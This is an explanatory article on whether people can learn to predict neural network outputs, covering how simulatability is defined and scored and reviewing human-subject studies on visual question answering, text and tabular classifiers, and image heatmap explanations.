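# Can people learn to predict what a neural network will do?

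## What it means to predict a neural network, and how prediction is scored

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic. An automatic process called training then adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Neural networks classify images, play chess and, in the form of language models, write text and computer code. People can't look up what a network will do with a new input, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

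People who work with one of these systems still form expectations about what it will do. A radiologist notices which scans a diagnostic program tends to misread, and a programmer learns which requests a coding assistant handles badly. Psychologists call the understanding behind such expectations a mental model. Since 2017, researchers have run experiments to test how accurate these mental models can get and whether practice or instruction improves them, at first with a program that answered questions about photographs and more recently with large language models.

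### What a person might forecast

After training, a network is a fixed function f that assigns an output f(x) to every input x. A person can try to predict the output itself or only whether it will be right or wrong, which is called failure prediction. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a review reads "I have had more fun at the dentist." Someone might predict that the network will probably label it "positive", since the sentence contains "fun" and no insult. Because there are only two labels and the person knows the review is negative, this is equivalent to predicting that the network will probably be wrong. With open questions, a person can predict an error without predicting the specific answer. For example, someone can be quite sure that a language model will get the capital of an obscure medieval duchy wrong and have no idea which town it will name.

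A person can also try to predict what happens inside the network. A unit is one internal element, such as a single artificial neuron, and each input gives it a measurable value called its activation. Someone could correctly predict whether a unit will have a high activation for the dentist review and still get the label wrong, because the label depends on many units.

A language model is a fixed function from a prompt to probabilities for the next word. Many products pick each word at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An experimenter who wants people to predict a single answer has to switch the randomness off, or record one answer and use it as the target.

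### Working a model out and guessing what it will do

Much of the vocabulary comes from two early papers on interpretability, the study of how to make models understandable to people. In one of them, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed testing explanations on human subjects. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, an explanation and the output, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. For example, if a model has refused a loan, the person must say what would have to change in the application for the model to approve it.

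Later experimenters reversed that last task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) edited the inputs to text and tabular classifiers themselves, then asked people what the model would do with the edited input. A question of this kind is whether a model would still refuse a loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more. They chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than one that relies on people to invent the edits. Counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting whether and how an output will change after an edit.

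The umbrella term, simulatability, has two meanings. For Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Some researchers still use the word that way, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), where the test is whether a human can inspect the whole model and calculate its output. For Hase and Bansal, a person has to predict the model's behavior on inputs they have not seen it answer, by any method and with or without access to the parameters. Most experiments on neural networks measure simulatability in this second sense, by how often the person's predictions are right.

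If predicting a model means working through its calculations by hand, we can measure the difficulty by counting the steps. Lipton pointed out that a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, may have an enormous number of branches, but any one input passes through only a few of them. A very large model may therefore need little work per prediction. He also doubted that any family of models is interpretable by nature, since a deep enough tree could be harder to follow than a small neural network.

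Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this on 1,000 people online in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and a neural network with three nodes in its hidden layer. For the regression and the network, a worksheet guided them through the arithmetic. They then had to give the output for a slightly altered input. They could still see their earlier calculations, but had no blanks for new ones. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on both questions. They analyzed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had made a real effort.

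| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People had just done the network's arithmetic themselves, some for more than half an hour, but most still could not predict what a small change would do.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs on each input. In one of their trees, an input that reaches an answer early takes 17 operations and another takes 32. With all the models, people took longer when there were more operations. Accuracy also fell as the count rose, but the trend was clear only for the trees. The regression and the network may have shown no clear trend because the counts covered a narrow range or because some people never understood the task. The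 researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the networks in their study required that many, so it is hard to separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. A large language model performs billions of operations for each word, far too many for anyone to work through by hand.

### Does seeing the workings help?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing a model's workings improves people's guesses about what it will predict, and whether better guesses help them catch its mistakes. The four experiments involved 3,800 people. The models were linear formulas for apartment prices in New York, much simpler than a neural network, but their simplicity let the researchers hold the predictions constant and vary only the presentation. Some participants saw a model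 that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the numbers inside the model, and the other half did not.

The two-feature formula comes to this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people who could see it predicted the model's prices markedly better than the other groups. But people who saw all eight numbers did worst, according to an analysis the researchers ran after the fact, so visibility alone does not explain the improvement.

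Participants were then shown an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, which is too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the floor plan. When asked what the apartment would really sell for, people who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The estimates of people who couldn't see the model's inner workings were further from its inflated figure. So the group best at predicting the output was among the worst at noticing that it was wrong. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

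The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and again in the fourth when a message on the screen pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange apartment. This explanation fits the results, but they did not record how participants reasoned. Whatever the explanation, being good at forward simulation does not make people good at failure prediction, so researchers have to measure the skill they want to study.

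### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a network answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. A person who knows all the answers but nothing about the network can predict that it will be correct every time. That person scores 80%, which could be mistaken for insight into the network.

The usual remedy is a balanced test set, in which the experimenter picks items so that the network is right on half and wrong on half. The same person with the same strategy now scores 50%, as a coin would. Partial knowledge of the subject doesn't help either. Let p be the share of items on which the network is right, and k the chance that the person knows the correct answer. If the person always forecasts the answer they themselves believe, and their mistakes are unrelated to the network's, they match the network with probability

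p × k + (1 − p) × (1 − k).

They agree with it when both are right and, because there are only two choices, when both are wrong. If p is one half, the expression equals one half for every value of k.

The weak point is the assumption that the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced tests, in which the network errs on half the items, with language models replacing humans as predictors. Some of these simulators saw only a task description and the possible labels, with no examples of the network's behavior, yet scored above 70% on several datasets. Matching the network on every item it got right would earn only 50 points, so they must also have matched it on at least 40% of its errors. The simulators had up to 15 billion parameters, and people may share fewer of a network's mistakes.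 But a person misled by the same ambiguous sentences as the network will also beat 50% without having learned anything about it.

The drawback of balancing is that the score no longer describes ordinary use. A person who correctly spots 60% of the network's successes and 60% of its failures scores 60% on the balanced set, which shows some knowledge of the network because guessing would score about 50%. They also score 60% on the natural mix of 80 successes and 20 failures, but they would score 80% there by assuming that the network is always right.

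### Baselines and leaks

If shared mistakes or plain familiarity with the task can lift a score, the score needs something to stand against. In research on explanation methods (procedures that produce information about why a model gave an output, such as a list of the most influential words) the comparison is with the same task minus the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the effect of an explanation as a difference:

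Δ = score with the explanation − score without it.

If a person scores 68% before reading explanations and 70% on the same items afterward, the explanations have added two points. Hase and Bansal measured human participants' accuracy before explanations as a baseline, and wrote in 2020 that no earlier forward-simulation test had done so. Their participants studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations attached, and predicted again. Seeing the examples a second time might help a little by itself, so this design may slightly overstate the benefit of the explanations.

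An apparent success can disappear when it is compared with a baseline. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five LLM simulators read transcripts of a language model's behavior and predicted what it would do after an edit. Adding the model's own account of its behavior did not improve their predictions over the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the model to explain itself, its account improved the weak simulators' predictions but made the strong simulators' predictions worse.

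Explanations can also reveal the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording of forward simulation allows this, because the person sees an explanation of the same output they have to name. One common method, LIME, approximates the model around a single input with a weighted sum, and its display includes a predicted probability for the output, so a person can read the answer off the display. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of items and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the model's output for the original input and asked people about an edited version. Half the edits left the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" would be right only half the time. They also made people answer every item, because skipping the hard ones can inflate a person's score.

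Free-text explanations can reveal the network's output less obviously. A sentence that praises the acting strongly suggests a "positive" label, even if the word never appears. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised a score that controls for how far an explanation reveals the output by itself. Hiding the labels does not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with numbered classes, the highest-scoring concept-based explanation was a dummy they had created. It told the simulator which profession each number stood for, but not how the network reached its decisions.

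### Scoring confidence

Percent correct gives a hesitant guess the same credit as a confident one. Someone deciding whether to double-check an output needs to know how sure to be, so some experiments ask for probabilities. A person is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the forecasts they make at 80% come true. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If the network is right on half the questions in a set, a person who always gives it a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

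Log loss rewards calibration and knowledge together. For each question, take the probability q that the person gave to what actually happened. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of q, and lower is better:

loss = −ln(q)

Under log loss, an answer of 50% receives a penalty of −ln(0.5), or 0.69, whatever the outcome. A forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it does not. Raising the forecast to 99% reduces the penalty for being right only slightly, to 0.01, but increases the penalty for being wrong to 4.61, more than six times the penalty for answering 50%. The penalty is infinite if someone is completely certain and wrong, so experimenters who use log loss generally cap the probabilities that people can enter.

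Two people who are each right on 80 of 100 forecasts can have very different average log losses. If one of them says 80% every time, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. If the other says 99% every time, it is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61, or about 0.93, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. If an event has a true chance t and a person states s, the expected loss is −t ln(s) − (1 − t) ln(1 − s). Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = t, so the best policy on average is to state the chance one believes, without exaggerating or understating one's confidence.

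A score of 0.69 indicates ignorance only when there are two equally likely outcomes. With four equally likely answers, a person who assigns each a probability of 25% scores 1.39 per question. And if a network is right 80% of the time, someone who knows only this can say "80% likely to be right" about every item and average 0.50, the same as the calibrated forecaster above, without being able to tell the network's successes from its failures.

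## Training people on fifty answers from a visual question-answering model

*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) was one of the first attempts to teach people to predict a neural network. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues showed members of the public 50 of a model's answers to a question about photographs, then tested them on 50 new photographs. Answering ordinary English questions about images is called visual question answering (VQA). A year later, the same team added further conditions in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018).

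### A model with regular habits

The researchers nicknamed their model Vicki. They trained it on 248,349 pairs of questions and photographs, and it could give only the 1,000 most frequent answers in that data. It answered 62.2% of the questions in a standard test correctly, which was still competitive in 2017, though people score 83.3%.

The model's errors followed patterns. When asked the color of a small object, such as a soda can, it might name the dominant color of the whole scene. It often answered "2" to questions that begin with "How many" and "white" to questions about color. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes these tendencies in other models of the period. The model also could not reject a question with a false premise, so when asked the color of the grass in a photograph with no grass, it still named a color.

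Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, had already measured some of these habits in a model of the same design. When they fed it questions one piece at a time, its answer stopped changing by halfway through the question 49% of the time. They also tested 263 questions, each paired with at least 25 photographs. For 42% of the questions, the model gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs.

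The training data explains much of this. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "2" is the correct answer to 39% of the "How many" questions in Vicki's training dataset. For questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering "yes" is correct 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photograph and mostly asked about things they could see. Shortcuts like these raise a model's accuracy on the training examples, so training reinforces them. When Goyal and colleagues tested a model of Vicki's design on pairs of similar photographs with different correct answers, its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

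A person can learn shortcuts of this kind from examples because one short rule covers many cases. "It names the main color in the picture" is easy to notice and apply to a new photograph. Vicki also always gave the same answer to the same question about the same photograph. Later experiments support the idea that simple rules matter. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that people made better use of a program's advice when its errors followed a simpler rule. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by an algorithm and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When any of those conditions was missing, they did little better than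 chance, even if the algorithm was as simple as a word count.

### What people expected before any training

For a baseline, Chandrasekaran and colleagues told participants only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. In the failure-prediction task, 88 people judged whether Vicki would answer correctly on 1,000 question-photograph pairs. They did not see Vicki's answer, because they could have checked it against the photograph.

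They were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success (61.52%). With successes and failures weighted equally, they scored 54.24%, compared with 50% for always predicting success, so they knew a little about Vicki's weaknesses.

Most of their errors came from expecting Vicki to be right when it was wrong. They predicted success on 75.46% of the pairs, about 14 points above Vicki's actual success rate. Together, these figures imply that people expected a right answer on about 79% of the pairs that Vicki got right and about 70% of those it got wrong. They often expected it to count correctly, but models of this kind counted badly.

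In the second task, forward simulation, participants had to choose Vicki's exact answer from a menu of all 1,000 possible answers. To bring out the model's quirks, the researchers paired 300 of the 1,000 photographs with random questions, many of which made no sense for the picture. The 173 participants chose the right answer 24.81% of the time. Always choosing "yes", Vicki's most common answer, would have scored 15.79%.

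### Fifty examples with feedback

The researchers picked seven common questions, including "Is it raining?", "What time is it?" and "How many people are there?" Each participant saw one question with 100 different photographs. For the first 50, people in the trained group made a prediction and immediately learned whether Vicki was right, in the failure task, or what it had answered, in the exact-answer task. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier results. Another group went through the same number of photographs without feedback. The last 50 photographs were the test, with no feedback for either group.

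| | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.3% ("right") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Vicki's favorite answer to each question | not applicable | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback on 50 examples | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples therefore added 13 points in one task and 30 in the other. The exact-answer task left more to learn, since untrained people didn't know which of the 1,000 answers to expect. From the feedback, people learned that Vicki answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times, and that it usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the weather. They also learned that it answers the question about the number of people from the general layout of the scene, without counting carefully.

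The groups were very small, with an average of seven people each. The 2017 paper lists 28 participants in total across two tasks, each done with and without feedback. A difference of 30 points is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the sizes of the two gains are only rough estimates.

The researchers also trained fourteen people on montages of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer, which they had to guess. These people scored 68.7% during training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single photographs. On the test, which used single photographs, they scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the other group. A montage makes the common element obvious, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that looking for it distracts people from the details that determine the answer for a single photograph. Another possible explanation is that people do better on a test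 that resembles their training.

### Knowledge of the model or of common answers?

People could achieve some of the 30-point gain without understanding how Vicki responds to a photograph. A person who learned only its most common answer to a question, such as "kitchen" for "What room is this?", and repeated it 50 times would score 31.4% on average, 10 points more than the untrained group. Trained people scored almost 20 points above this score, so they must have used the photographs too.

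But people may have used the examples only to learn which answers Vicki tends to give. Someone who knows that the expected reply is "daytime" or "night" can look at the picture and choose the sensible one, which will match Vicki's answer whenever Vicki is right. They can do this without learning what mistakes Vicki makes. A third group, given a list of Vicki's usual answers to the question but no examples, would have shown how much this matters, but the experiment didn't include one.

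The mismatched photographs are some evidence that people learned more than vocabulary. In the exact-answer task the researchers drew the photographs at random, and a question paired at random with a photograph in this dataset is irrelevant to it about 79% of the time. If a picture has no animal in it, knowing that does not help anyone guess which animal Vicki will give as its answer. But the proportion of irrelevant questions is probably lower for the seven questions in the experiment, because "Is it raining?" and "What time is it?" apply to many photographs.

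The 13-point gain in failure prediction is harder to interpret. Each person saw only one question, so they would quickly learn from the feedback whether Vicki was usually right or wrong on it. If Vicki was right on 90% of the photographs for one question and 20% for another, a person could score 90% on the first by always answering "right", or 80% on the second by always answering "wrong", without looking at the photographs. The researchers report Vicki's success rate only over all seven questions (58.3%), which can't rule this out. They also trained a program on about 81,000 examples to predict Vicki's failures from the question and the photograph, and it scored only 65% on the same test. The program could have learned each question's success rate too, so people, who scored 76%, had probably learned something more.

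Much of what people learned may also apply to other models. The 2017 paper mentions informal studies in which people's skill at predicting one visual question-answering (VQA) model carried over to another, but it gives no numbers. It also reports that a VQA researcher scored 80% on a short failure-prediction test without feedback, while a computer-vision researcher from outside that specialty scored 60%. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but both observations make sense if models trained on the same data share the same shortcuts.

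At least one of these habits was still present in models built long after Vicki. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five models counted perfectly in the original pictures. In the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched prior knowledge instead, such as two legs for a chicken. Anyone who knew this habit could have predicted about three in four of the answers, although the researchers chose the pictures to provoke it and did not ask people to make predictions. Researchers were still building tests for the same weakness in 2026, including *CounterCount*.

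### Confidence scores and attention maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected that people would predict Vicki better if they could also see something of its internal state. They tried three displays:

- a bar chart of the probabilities of Vicki's five most likely answers, without the answers themselves
- attention maps, which color the regions of the photograph and the words of the question according to the weight the model gives them
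- Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions that contributed most to the chosen answer

None of the three displays made a statistically significant difference in either task. The 2018 paper reports the same for people who saw a display but got no feedback, and for people who saw it only during training. The main comparison had about 14 people per display and task, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but no display had an effect close to that of feedback.

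The bar chart contained little information that could help people predict whether Vicki would fail. A program that predicted failure from Vicki's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, barely more than the 58.3% for always predicting success. A small neural network trained on the five highest probabilities reached 61.4%. The same kind of network reached 81% when it received all 1,000 probabilities, so the useful information was mostly in the probabilities that people did not see.

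The maps, however, did contain useful information. A network trained on the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for the one that used the question and the photograph. But it had tens of thousands of examples from which to learn what the maps meant, and people had 50 at most. A map shows where in the photograph the important regions are, and people still have to work out which answer will result. An example of Vicki's answer directly shows them the kind of thing they have to predict. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the displays that weren't there.

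An attention map that highlights the relevant part of a picture is also a poor sign that the model will answer correctly. One participant complained that Vicki could focus on the right spot and still be wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, later confirmed with another VQA model that people expect a right answer when the map highlights the relevant region. The maps' average correlation with records of where humans look to answer the same questions was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so the cue was almost useless for predicting whether the model would be right. However, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found that several kinds of explanation helped people foresee a model's errors.

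### Showing people similar photographs

Internal information may be easier for people to use when they get it as examples. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this with a classifier that decides whether a photograph relates to baseball. A neural network first turns the photograph into 4,096 numbers, called features, and a second program uses them to assign the label. The researchers compressed the features into a two-dimensional map on which photographs with similar features lie close together. If a soccer photograph's nearest neighbors are all baseball scenes, the classifier may well mistake it for baseball.

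The 149 participants predicted the classifier's label for 60 photographs, in three blocks of 20, and learned the actual label after each one. One group saw only the photographs. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted the correct label would have scored 14 out of 20 in each block.

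| Average correct out of 20 | Photograph only | With neighbors from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

By the last block, seeing the neighbors raised people's scores by 1.5 photographs out of 20, but only to just above 14. People did better when more of the neighbors matched the label the classifier then gave, which suggests that many of them went with the majority. The researchers had picked photographs whose neighbors would often belong to the other category, so the display might matter less for an ordinary selection.

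The group without neighbors stayed below 14 throughout, even though it received about as much feedback as Vicki's trainees. One likely reason is that the classifier's mistakes followed no rule that people could easily spot. One participant wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment. Higher scorers tended to revise their ideas, such as by deciding that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

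The neighbors made the model easier to predict but, as with the apartment prices, they also made people worse at judging the facts. Before each prediction, participants said whether they themselves thought the photograph was about baseball. In the group that saw neighbors, accuracy on this easy question fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, or about one extra mistake in every 20 photographs. The other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suspect that the neighbors changed how people saw the photograph.

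## Do explanations help people predict classifiers of text, tables and images?

The displays that failed to help people predict Vicki might still work for a simpler model, such as a classifier with only two labels. In 2020, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions about two such networks from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network labeled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time.

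They tested five explanation methods:

- LIME fits its weighted sum to the network's outputs for many slightly altered copies of the input. People saw five features, such as words, with their weights.
- Anchor searches for a short rule, such as the presence of one word, that makes the same output very likely whenever it holds.
- The prototype method is a network of its own. It gives an input the label of the most similar of its stored examples, then displays that example and the features that mattered most for the match.
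- The decision-boundary method finds a small set of edits that would change the output and applies them one at a time, with a running score.
- The composite method combines the other four in one display.

In the forward test, people first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the network's output. They then predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without being able to look back at the examples. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, still with no explanations to look at.

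In the counterfactual test, people predicted the network's output for edited inputs in two rounds. In both rounds they could see the original input, its true label and the network's output for it. In the second round they could also consult an explanation of that output as they answered, whereas in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from the explanations.

### Two gains among twenty comparisons

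Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted the classifier's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. It counts each answer twice, once under the type of data and once under the type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
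|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these twenty numbers are statistically distinguishable from zero: LIME's 11.25 points on income records and the prototype method's 9.53 points in the counterfactual test. Both are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. Hase and Bansal aimed for at least three complete tests of each method on each kind of data, so LIME's gain is based on 179 answers from a few people.

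The number of comparisons weakens the two results further. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one "significant" result. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 for ten. Neither result meets that threshold, since the p-values are 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for prototypes. Both results are suggestive but need to be repeated with more people.

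But the intervals are wide, so the other methods may have worked too. For example, the decision-boundary method's effect on reviews could be anywhere from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

### The "bittersweet" review

One item from the counterfactual test shows how an explanation can describe one output reasonably well without helping people predict the next one. The network labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. A program then swapped some words for related ones, producing "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," which the network labeled negative. After seeing explanations, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13, and no explanation method improved accuracy over the first round.

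Anchor's rule for the original sentence was that the output would probably stay positive as long as the word "bittersweet" was present. The edit removed that word, so the rule gave no information about the new sentence.

LIME's explanation pointed to the wrong answer. It gave a baseline of 0.91 in favor of "positive" and listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04. Even if all five weights counted against "positive", the total could not fall below 0.71, and the label changes at about 0.5. A reader who added up the weights correctly would have confidently predicted "positive".

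The decision-boundary method showed a different edit that made the output negative by replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy" and making two other changes. People had to judge whether "teary" was close enough to "sappy" to have the same effect. The prototype method showed a favorable review of another film with no important words marked, so people had to guess what the two reviews had in common.

Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. Anchor gives a sufficient condition, but someone predicting the effect of an edit needs to know what is necessary. When an edit keeps the important words, the same explanations can work. The network classified another review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME attributed this to "funny" and "moment", and the edit kept both words and replaced "sucks"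 with the similar "bothers". With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 answers were right, compared with 3 of 6 before people saw the explanations.

The odd wording of the edited sentences may have made the test harder. No reviewer would write "devoid events", and people have little experience of how a human or a machine would interpret it.

### Letting people edit the input

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people experiment to test their hunches, which they can't do with a fixed set of examples. The 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few reliable ideas of their own. One classifier was a weighted sum of the words in the review and was 88% accurate. The other was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018,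 and was 90% accurate.

For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's label. They then rewrote the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that label, without changing what the review said about the stay. The label and confidence updated as they edited. Most groups also saw explanations, mainly highlighted words, during the 20 training reviews, but no group saw them during the 10 test reviews. Arora and colleagues put a test review after every two training reviews because Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they learned. People made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier respond to about 225 different texts.

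| Classifier and explanation | Labels predicted correctly | Drop in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Weighted sum, its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights plus 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

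Integrated gradients scores each word by adding up its influence as the input changes step by step from blank to the real text. The linear imitation is a weighted sum that the researchers trained to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT on 88% of them.

None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to how well people predicted either classifier. The group without explanations scored 57.1%, about what people could get by ignoring BERT and guessing the correct label for each review. If people label 60% of reviews correctly and BERT labels 90% correctly, their labels will match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated to BERT's. The scores cover all 30 reviews, including the first few guesses, so they could hide some improvement toward the end.

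The result for the weighted sum is more surprising, because researchers often describe such models as easy to understand. The participants had the true weights, and the classifier only added them up. But a review has many words, and the label depends on the total of their weights. In earlier experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants struggled with a formula that had only eight features.

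People did learn something, however. The group with cue words, a list of the 20 words that counted most toward each label, lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on the test reviews, more than twice as much as the group without explanations. They changed its label on 32% of the reviews, compared with 12%. Yet they were no better at predicting the label in the first place. A weighted sum shows why these skills can come apart:

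score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x stands for a word in the review and each w for its weight. A person can lower the score by deleting one word they know has a positive weight, but to predict the label they need to know whether the sum of all the terms is above or below zero. Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks for comparing explanation methods, because editing revealed differences that prediction did not. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how to influence a classifier, but it doesn't help someone who has to predict its output.

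### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Explanations had their clearest success in an experiment with images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how much an explanation method helps with a ratio they called Utility:

Utility-K = accuracy after K examples with explanations ÷ accuracy after K examples without them

A Utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Each person studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted the output for seven new images without seeing explanations. They did this three times, so the total number of images studied (K) was 5, 10 and then 15. The overall Utility is the area under the curve through the three scores, which is roughly their average.

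Each task had eight groups, and each participant was in only one. Six groups each saw explanations from a different method, and a seventh saw none. The eighth saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image but were unrelated to the network, in case any colorful map made people pay more attention. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz and attention checks, or about 30 per group. The results therefore describe people who had shown that they could read such maps.

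All six methods produce heatmaps. The oldest, Saliency, marks each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the score for a label. SmoothGrad averages such maps over 80 slightly noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. Grad-CAM, which had not helped with Vicki, gives a blurrier map. The other two are integrated gradients and a simpler related method, gradient times input.

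The researchers gave people three kinds of images:

- Huskies and wolves. The network had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal. It was right on half the images.
- Leaves from two plant families that look alike to a layperson. The network had found differences in details such as the veins and the edges.
- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network often confused the two species, and again it was right on half the images.

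The table gives accuracy in the last of the three sessions.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
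| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |

With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy from 62.9% to 84.1%. Over the three sessions, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. The gains were smaller on the leaves, where only Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients clearly helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's blurry maps suit a large feature such as a snowy background, while Saliency's fine-grained maps suit veins and edges. No method clearly helped with foxes.

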